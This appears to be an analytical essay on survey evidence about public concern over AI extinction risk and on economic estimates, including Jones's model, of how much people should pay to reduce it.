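Many people evidently care whether humanity continues, but they give this less weight than the deaths of several billion people. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, people also preferred a small population that lasts a very long time, such as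 a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner.

Expected deaths may also explain why people needed the chance of extinction to be 30% before they put it first, a figure that Coleman and colleagues find remarkably high and cannot account for. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people over a century equals an expected 4 million deaths a year. Road crashes kill a little over 1 million people a year, while all causes together kill about 60 million, most of them through disease. Someone who ranked problems by expected deaths would therefore place extinction above car crashes and below healthcare, as the 251 Americans did on average. At 30%, the expected toll would be 24 million a year, and the case for ranking extinction first would be much stronger. Few participants can have done this calculation, and it ignores how much good each extra dollar would do. But it shows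 that a person can rank extinction sixth without being careless about her own survival or confused about probability.

A person who judges disasters by the number of victims will want protection from an AI disaster that kills 80% of humanity almost as much as from one that kills everyone. If campaigners and pollsters ask only about extinction, they miss other AI disasters that this person would pay to avoid.

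### What people mention without a prompt

Researchers had just brought up extinction with everyone who gave the answers above. AI's salience, meaning how much people think about it unprompted, is much lower.

In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain for Rethink Priorities (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). They asked respondents to type in the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and weighted the answers to match the British population. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25%. Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters.

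When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction in 2023, 17% chose AI. YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each, while nearly all of Elsey and Moss's named three without a list, so AI should have come up more often in the unprompted answers if people had it in mind equally in both surveys. Climate change did come up more often, at 58% compared with 38% from the list. Elsey and Moss suggest that many people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, or that they do but worry about looking silly. The second explanation may have weakened since 2024, now that the heads of AI companies say publicly that AI could cause extinction.

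A prompt can also inflate people's estimates of the risk. Elsey and Moss mention an earlier Rethink Priorities survey in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI before 2100 at about 15%. Coleman and colleagues' American participants gave a median of only 5% for extinction from all causes combined. Since AI can't be more likely to end humanity than all causes together, at least one of these medians depends heavily on how the question was asked. The 2018 survey's write-up reports that the researcher Spencer Greenberg asked two samples of over 200 people each the same question about the next 50 years and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%. Most people probably have no number in mind until someone asks for one. In the 2018 survey, 49 of the 395 participants volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction.

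The longest-running measure of salience in the United States comes from Gallup, which asks people by telephone every month to say in their own words what the most important problem facing the country is. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. The category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1% in both August and September, and less than half a percent in May, June and July. Some people who worry about AI may have mentioned jobs instead, but unemployment and jobs together drew only 1% in September. Each month's margin of error is several times larger than the technology category's share (4 points for the 1,200 adults interviewed in July; Gallup, 2026), so the rise from under half a percent to 1% means very little.

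A score of 1% doesn't show that people dismiss the danger. Climate change, pollution and the environment also got 1% between them in September, even though climate change was the most common answer when Britons listed causes of extinction. Gallup asks about one country's problems today, so its question is a poor measure of concern about either problem. Its September interviews also began on the 1st, a week before Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay put AI risk in the news. Still, politicians who look at what voters raise unprompted will find almost nothing about AI in these answers, and the same is probably true in other countries. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, the leading concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety.

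### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

People who want stricter rules on AI have therefore tried to find out which dangers would move the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Because participants had to choose, they could not call every message very important.

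Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. It ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to help mobilise the public behind policies against AI risk. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But they did set out to argue that campaigns should talk about concrete harms, and they wrote the messages themselves. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could lower its average a lot. Without a single line about an AI therapist, the mental health theme's average would have been neutral. A poor message may have lowered the existential risk theme's average in the same way, though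 they found that the theme mattered more than the style of message.

Their explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, find it hard to imagine exponential growth, and pay most attention to what they can connect with their own lives. For example, parents can picture their child becoming attached to a chatbot far more easily than they can picture human extinction.

The test measured which message people found most compelling, not whether it led them to sign a petition or call a politician. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so the winning theme may produce less political action than its score suggests. Extinction's last place doesn't mean that people don't care about it, because the scores are relative and some theme had to finish last.

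The test also predates the events of 2026, and later polls suggest that loss of control has become a more prominent concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, but about as many said it of protecting workers as of keeping control, which suggests that the public now ranks control about as high as jobs.

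The comparison with 2025 is weak, however. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they could call both extremely important, and they might have done the same a year earlier. "Human control" also covers much more than extinction. One person interviewed for the report, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but said he could do nothing to control where AI was heading.

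Concern about nearer harms has also been growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 7 in 10 Americans opposed building an AI data centre near them, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed. Concern about extinction may well have grown, then, and still rank behind concern about jobs. Repeating the 2025 test with the same 18 messages would settle this at little cost.

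### Does everyone want to avoid extinction?

The argument that AI safety is in everyone's interest assumes that everyone wants humanity to survive. In Coleman and colleagues' first three studies, 66% to 70% of participants said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 21% to 27% said neither good nor bad, and 6% to 9% said good. Those who did not call it bad may still want to go on living. The question covered extinction at any time in those 100 years, and a 60-year-old could be indifferent to extinction 90 years from now but appalled by it next year.

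Religious belief also complicates the assumption. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, by Matthew Billet and colleagues, draws on a main study of 1,409 Americans and six pilot studies with 2,079 participants, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third of those in the main study believed the world would end within their lifetime.

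That is hard to reconcile with a median estimate of 5% for extinction within a century. In the 2018 survey, only 13% of participants put the chance of extinction over 100 years at 50% or more. The samples differ, and many believers probably also take "the end of the world" to mean something other than extinction. They may expect a divine judgement after which the faithful live on, and some of them look forward to it.

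Billet and colleagues measured five aspects of apocalyptic beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence a person has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, attitudes to global risks, including technological ones, varied greatly with these beliefs. People who thought the end was near and humans would cause it saw more danger and supported more extreme action against it. People who thought divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventive measures.

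Believing that the world will end soon can raise or lower a person's demand for AI safety, depending on who they expect to end it. Someone who expects careless engineers to do it has good reason to pay for safety research, while someone who expects God to do it at a time of his choosing may value her life just as much but think the research can't prevent it.

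## Will people accept slower AI in exchange for safety?

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI in exchange for safety. When pollsters mention that safety rules would slow AI down, between 62% and 86% still choose the rules, and about three in four put safe development ahead of beating other countries. These answers are better evidence of demand than expressions of worry, because respondents are told what they would give up. But many respondents probably don't expect to lose anything from slower AI, and many are thinking of harms other than extinction.

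### Why the cost should be in the question

Suppose 90% of a town's residents tell a pollster they want quieter streets. When asked whether they would accept a lower speed limit that adds five minutes to the drive to work, 55% say yes. The other 35% want quieter streets, but not enough to accept the longer drive, so the 55% is the better measure of demand.

The figure is still too high if some of those residents don't drive. A retired man who walks everywhere loses nothing by agreeing to the speed limit. A cyclist who hates fast cars might want the limit even if it did nothing about the noise. Naming a drawback therefore tests demand only among people who believe the drawback is real and expect it to hurt them.

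Many poll questions about the pace of AI don't include a tradeoff, so the answers show whether people want AI to develop faster or slower, but not what they would give up for it. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 72% preferred to slow AI development while 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, as the Los Angeles Times reports. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

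### Slower development

In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 US adults, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. When asked about AI guardrails with no drawback mentioned, 91% called them important. The poll also found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% had little or no concern. It ran from 24 to 27 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

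Quinnipiac also asked which of four statements about what American AI companies should do came closest to respondents' own view. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report, says 14% chose the current pace and 5% chose going faster.

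Support in this one sample falls as the measure gets more drastic. 86% of respondents support standards that might slow AI, 77% support slowing or stopping it, and 30% support stopping it. That is roughly what we would expect if people want safety but also want some of what AI offers. A CBS News poll published on 18 September also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

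Three polls from 2025 made people choose between safety and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a nationally representative survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on America's technological rivalry with China. Respondents chose between keeping the rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* offered voters "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", or fewer rules even if AI becomes riskier. The Axios Harris poll, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), asked whether businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast and risk mistakes.

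| Poll | Date | Safety, even if slower | Speed, or against the rules | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Gallup | 2025 | 80% | 9% | Vigers and Lall |
| Axios Harris | 2025 | 77% | 23% | The Daily Beast |
| Change Research | March 2025 | 62% | 20% | Change Research |

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever the interviewer proposes, which may have raised Quinnipiac's 86%. That tendency can't explain Gallup's 80%, because Gallup's respondents chose between two options that each had a drawback. Change Research's lower figure may reflect the word "strict", since Gallup asked only about maintaining rules. The word "fair" may also have put off some conservatives who would have accepted "safe".

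If slower AI felt like a sacrifice, we would expect people who use AI a lot to be less willing to accept it. The evidence is mixed. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred the slower approach, compared with 63% of millennials, who probably use AI more at work. But Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a careful approach, even though they were three times as likely to use AI every month. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) also found that AI use has grown significantly in the past year, and the table shows no sign that support for safety has fallen as use has grown.

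### Losing ground to other countries

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. For Americans who agree with him about China, slower AI has an easily understood downside.

The most direct test is a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, which ended on 20 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 3 points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% thought it more important for the United States to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

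The same people were less sure about a slowdown. When asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and about a third weren't sure or didn't answer. So at least 18% of the sample chose safety over staying ahead but didn't say a slowdown would be good. Some of them may think companies can be careful and fast at once, in which case they weren't agreeing to give up anything.

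In December 2025, Fox News put a similar choice to 1,001 registered voters drawn at random from a voter file. About 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

Support for caution depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred "a careful controlled approach", which the question described as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. Another question described a more ambitious policy, in which the United States would use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 50% chose that,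 while 23% chose to outpace China. The share who choose to race is similar in all three polls, at 20% to 23%, but support for caution ranges from 50% to about 80%.

Other pollsters asked about safety and competition separately. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). At least half the sample must have given both answers, and we don't know which goal they would have given up. The Associated Press and NORC found that about 8 in 10 called human control of AI extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that a similar share, 43%, thought it was extremely or very important for the United States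 to lead the world in AI. Quinnipiac's 69% is higher probably because it includes people who think staying ahead is only somewhat important.

Some Americans may see little to lose from slowing AI because they think the United States has already lost its lead. Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans think China is more advanced in AI as think the United States is, although many weren't sure.

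Saying that one cares about China also requires no sacrifice. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app on both main American app stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults use TikTok. We should therefore be as cautious about the 69% who want to stay ahead of China as about the 81% who put safety first.

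The United States would give up much less by slowing AI if China slowed down too. American voters are almost evenly divided on whether to seek international coordination. In a survey of 1,002 voters in May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51% wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted the United States to act independently. Six in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, and six in 10 Republicans opposed it.

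### Lost benefits and higher prices

Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI, according to CBS News, so they have something to lose if AI arrives later. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025 and found them receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI, so it is unlikely that people support such rules only because they haven't considered the downside.

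Public First's question for Politico did mention the benefits of advanced AI, and only 48% supported a pause, far below the 77% in the Quinnipiac poll who wanted to slow or stop AI. Mentioning the benefits may have lowered support, but so may the lack of an option for people who wanted AI to slow down without pausing.

None of these questions asks people to pay a higher price. In public debate, people associate higher prices with faster AI. According to Claims Journal, much of the opposition to data centres comes from a surge in electricity prices, and 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. A homeowner could support slower AI to save money on electricity, but her answer would look like willingness to make a sacrifice for safety.

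### How much risk would people accept?

A survey can also measure demand for safety by asking how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for AI's benefits. Suppose a teacher would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade, but believes the actual chance is 1 in 100. She wants the risk to be 100 times lower before companies develop AI further. If nobody can make it that low, her answer implies that companies should stop.

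The teacher names no sum of money, but she would rather go without the benefits of more advanced AI, whatever she thinks those are, than accept a risk above 1 in 10,000. A neighbour who, like her, puts the risk at 1 in 100 but would accept 1 in 50 is content for development to continue. Although they agree about the danger, the teacher demands more safety. Because neither of them has to pay, their incomes matter less than they would in a question about a tax.

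How large a reduction people want depends on whose estimate of the risk we use. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. If he is right, the teacher should want the risk to be at least 1,000 times lower, even though the level she would accept is the same.

The weakness of this method is that few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. Answers about acceptable risk could easily vary as much as the extinction risk estimates in Spencer Greenberg's two samples, whose medians differed by a factor of 100,000. Comparisons with familiar risks would help, such as asking whether AI should be as safe as a year of driving or a single flight. Respondents also need to know what they would give up for a lower risk, because otherwise "zero" is the obvious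 answer.

The 30% threshold that Coleman and colleagues found measures when people would put extinction first, not how much risk they would accept. Someone could name 30% and still refuse to let a company run a 1% risk, just as a city can forbid drunk driving without making it the mayor's main concern.

### Does slower AI cost the respondents anything?

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to hurt their daily lives more than it helps, while 34% expected the reverse. For people in the larger group, slower AI may be a benefit in itself rather than a sacrifice they make for safety.

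Support among the 34% who expect AI to do them good is better evidence of demand than the 86% support in the whole sample, because these people think they have something to lose if AI slows down. Only 14% of the sample did not support safety standards that might slow AI. Even if all of them were among the 34%, the remaining 20% of the sample both expected to gain from AI and supported the standards. So at least 59% of those who expect to benefit from AI would accept slower development for the sake of safety.

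We still don't know how long a delay people would accept. Quinnipiac's phrase "even if it slows down AI development" could mean a month or 20 years. The poll could have found 86% support if all of those people would wait a decade, or if 86% would accept a delay of a month but only 60% a year and 25% a decade. A pollster could find out by asking different respondents about different delays and measuring how quickly support falls as the delay gets longer.

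Most respondents probably also expect the burden to fall on someone else. Companies would have to pay for the tests and delay their products, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the people who run those companies. People who distrust AI executives may like rules that cost those executives money. The people a delay would hurt most, such as patients whose treatment arrives two years later, mostly don't know they are in that group.

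Voting for safety can require a bigger sacrifice, because a voter may have to give up a candidate she prefers on other issues. According to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), about 7 in 10 respondents told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who wants guardrails and slower AI. The question covered only AI, so respondents could choose the cautious candidate without giving up anything on other issues. Jain reports that only 6% of voters in the survey by The Argument named AI as one of their top two issues, so few would be likely to give up much else for it.

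### How much of the support comes from fear of extinction?

Safety standards could protect people from fraud and job losses as well as extinction, and poll respondents can support them without saying why. The Associated Press interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old science teacher in Utah, about its poll. She regularly uses AI to write assignments and tests, so she might lose something if AI developed more slowly. She still wants regulation, and rejects the argument that America has to do whatever China does, but the reasons she gave were concerns about children, teenagers and privacy.

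Many Americans share her priorities. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Far fewer, 33%, saw a high risk of extinction.

When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. We can't treat the 33% as the share who are thinking of extinction, because humans could also use AI to cause it, for example by designing a virus, and an autonomous agent could do great damage without killing everyone.

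The Quinnipiac figures can be used to estimate the most that fear of extinction could add to support for the standards. 86% supported the standards but only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of the sample supported them without that concern. That is at least 48% of the 27% who weren't concerned or gave no answer. If everyone lost their fear of extinction and then answered as this 27% did, support would be at least 48%, so the fear would account for at most 38 of the 86 points. Even that is probably too high, because people who aren't worried about survival are likely to worry less about AI's other dangers too. People who are worried now would probably still support standards more than that group does, even if they lost this one fear.

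The earlier polls also suggest that fear of extinction plays a smaller role in support for safety rules. Gallup found 80% support in 2025, before the resignations and warnings of September 2026 put extinction in the news, and Quinnipiac found support only a few points higher afterward. If fear of extinction were the main reason people want such rules, we would expect a larger rise. But the two pollsters asked different questions, and support at 80% has little room to rise.

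Extinction again looks like a minority concern among the voters who care most about AI. The Argument found that 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. It also found that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, including 25% who did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly a third of the voters who prioritized AI.

Extinction may matter more to the 30% who want companies to stop than to the 47% who want them to slow down. A slowdown gives someone worried about her job more time, but someone who thinks the next system could kill her has good reason to want nobody to build it until its safety is clear. To test this, a pollster could tell half of respondents that a pause would lower only the risk of extinction, and the other half that it would reduce only fraud and job losses. Support for a pause in the first half would then come much closer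 to measuring what people would give up to avoid extinction.

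## What is lower extinction risk worth to people who count only their own lives?

An American who cares only about her own survival should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying from AI, if she values her safety as highly as US government agencies assume. That is more than a year's average income.

Nobody has observed people paying for lower extinction risk, so economists estimate what they would pay from other choices, mainly the jobs people take, and apply the result to AI. The estimate assumes that people treat AI like other dangers, believe the stated risk and have some way to buy protection.

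### The value of a statistical life

Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe jobs that need the same skills. Suppose a roofer could do similar work on the ground, where his chance of dying would be lower by 1 in 100,000. He stays on the roof only if it pays at least $100 more. Dividing $100 by 1 in 100,000 gives $10 million, the value he implicitly puts on his remaining life (Center for Growth and Opportunity, 2020). In practice, researchers compare wages and death rates across many jobs and try to adjust for everything else that affects pay.

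The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies the same calculation to a hypothetical group of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The life saved is "statistical" because nobody can tell in advance whose it will be. EPA stresses that $10 million is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

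Purchases of safety equipment provide similar evidence. A driver who pays $300 for an airbag that lowers her chance of dying by 3 in 100,000 values her life at $10 million or more, and a neighbour who turns down the same airbag values his at less. A weakness of this method is that it assumes both of them know how well the airbag works. A buyer who thinks it is twice as effective as it is will seem to value her life at twice what she does.

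An executive order requires US agencies to analyse the economic effects of their regulations, so they need a figure for the value of a statistical life. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, they estimate how many deaths a rule will prevent and multiply by this value. EPA (2024) says the value would ideally reflect the type of risk and the people who face it, but agencies rarely have the time or money for a new study, so they use values from existing ones. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* notes that the White House budget office advised agencies in 2003 to prefer evidence from people's behaviour over evidence from surveys.

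The value of a statistical life is usually rounded to $10 million, which is now a little low. The Department of Transportation (DOT) reviewed recent studies and settled on $9.1 million for 2012 in its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013). It has since adjusted the figure for prices and incomes, and its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025.

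### The price of a 1% risk

A 1% chance of death is 1,000 times the roofer's extra risk. If each unit of risk is worth the same to him, he should pay 1,000 times as much to avoid it, or $100,000. The Department of Transportation's figure gives $142,000.

US GDP per person is about $85,000, so either sum is more than the average American produces in a year. That is more reasonable than it seems, because the payment protects all of a person's remaining life, which might be 40 years. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

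Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish her own death from human extinction, since she loses the same years in both. She would pay the same to avoid extinction as to avoid an equally likely fatal fall from a roof, so economists can apply the value roofers place on avoiding such falls to extinction. Most people are not purely selfish, however. A mother would probably pay more to avoid a 1% chance of extinction than a 1% chance of dying in a car crash, because extinction would also kill her children.

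Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) and Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks. Shulman and Thornley later used it to argue for government spending. None of these arguments depended on AI in particular. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to AI in a formal model.

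### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how a single person who represents everyone should divide her income between consumption and "mitigation", meaning anything that lowers the risk from AI. He assumes that companies will develop AI.

Call her income y, her consumption c and her mitigation spending x, so that c + x = y. The model has a first period of perhaps ten years, at the end of which AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). The more she spends, the lower this probability. If she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life, which is worth V, discounted by a factor β because it lies in the future. She chooses x to maximise

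u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption in the first period.

She should keep moving money into mitigation until the last dollar does her as much good there as it would in consumption. Economists call this the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction she loses by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the reduction in risk that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects.

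Jones rewrites the condition in terms of s, the share of income that goes to mitigation. Let η be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. By definition, −δ′(x) equals ηδ/x. Substituting this into the condition, then multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c, gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

The left side is mitigation spending divided by consumption, and the right side is the product of three factors:

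- The effectiveness of spending, η. Jones considers it plausible that spending 1% more would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, so he uses 0.01.
- The size of the risk, δ. He uses 1% over the next two decades.
- The value of the rest of her life, as a multiple of her consumption. Average consumption in the United States was $56,000 in 2023, and $10 million is about 180 times that.

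Multiplying these gives his lower bound:

s/(1 − s) ≥ 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The share s is almost the same, at just under 1.8%. Because the factors multiply, someone who thinks the risk is 2% should spend about twice as much, and someone who thinks spending is a tenth as effective should spend about a tenth as much.

### What the model recommends

To find the best amount to spend, and not just a lower bound, Jones has to assume how quickly spending lowers the risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, bringing the risk down from 1% to 0.75%. He also assumes people have ten years to act.

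The optimum is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
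| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

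Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar spent on mitigation would do more good if consumed. In the model, this happens if the initial risk is only 0.1%, or if mitigation is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give the exact amount to spend but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

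### A problem with the baseline

The baseline is inconsistent with the simple calculation that motivates it. Suppose an American who consumes the average $56,000 a year gives up 15.8% of it every year for ten years. She pays about $88,000 in total, and her risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000 to her, less than half of what she pays.

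The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years as a single period, with spending throughout, but Jones enters the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times one year's consumption, but only about 18 times ten years' consumption. The model therefore counts a ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year.

In his equations, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. If we count ten years of sacrifice, the best share of GDP to spend is 8.3% when the risk is 5%, rather than when it is 0.5%, and 15.8% when the risk is 10%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best share is zero. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower that risk by only 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 to each person, less than half of what they consume in a year.

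The lower bound falls to 1.8% of one year's income in total, or about 0.18% a year for ten years. For the United States, that is still around $56 billion a year, but the bound depends entirely on the assumption that η is at least 0.01.

A simpler test doesn't require the model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. At $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. So a selfish person who thinks the risk is 1% should support his proposal if she thinks the money would work about three times as well as he assumes. If she thinks the risk is 5%, she should support it even on his assumption, because the reduction would be five times as large.

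### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones also draws a comparison with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk, so a comparable sacrifice might be worthwhile.

This is closer to observed behaviour than anything else in his argument, since many people chose to stay at home and gave up real income. Jones is wary of relying on it too heavily, because the pandemic was relatively short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. He and two co-authors estimated in 2020 that society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

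The comparison also leaves out how many deaths the sacrifice prevented. At today's incomes, 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person. If the sacrifice saved 0.3% of the population, Americans paid about $1.1 million per life saved, far below the $10 million that agencies use. If it saved 0.03%, they paid about $11 million. Without knowing which is closer to the truth, we can't tell whether the pandemic supports or undermines the standard value of life.

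People also had better reasons to act against Covid-19 than they have to act against AI risk. They could see others dying, and someone who stayed at home directly protected herself, whereas a donation to AI safety research protects the donor no more than it protects anyone else. But Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose, while extinction would also kill the young, who have the most years to lose.

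### Giving up most of consumption

Other economists have estimated much higher figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much consumption a benevolent planner deciding for all of humanity would give up to remove the risk. The planner would give up at least 70% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In their central case, the planner would give up 87.5% every year, forever. Even if the chance of immediate extinction were 1%, with a further 1% chance that AI goes fatally wrong 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10%.

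These shares are not comparable with Jones's. The planner is choosing between a risky future and a safe one in which advanced AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year. Someone who gives up 87.5% of her consumption keeps only an eighth of it, but growth that fast would return it to today's level in about seven years and keep raising it. Few people alive today have any prospect of such growth, and a person on an ordinary salary could not live on an eighth of it while waiting.

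The planner also cares about people not yet born, although a 3% annual discount rate gives the distant future little weight. So Growiec and Prettner's figures don't measure what a selfish person would pay now. They do show that the more people expect to gain from AI, the more they should give up to make sure they live to enjoy it.

### From tiny risks to large ones

The roofer wants $100 to take a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, but we can't safely infer from that what he would want for a risk of 1 in 100. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2017) describes the value of a statistical life as a tool for small changes in fairly small risks.

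People cannot pay more than they have. A bus driver who earns $50,000 a year and has $10,000 in savings cannot pay $100,000 at once. She could pay $10,000 a year for ten years, but that is a fifth of her income, and each further dollar would mean giving up something more important, perhaps restaurant meals for the first thousand dollars and her home for the tenth. The amount she would pay to avoid a risk therefore rises more slowly than the risk, and $100,000 is probably too high for her.

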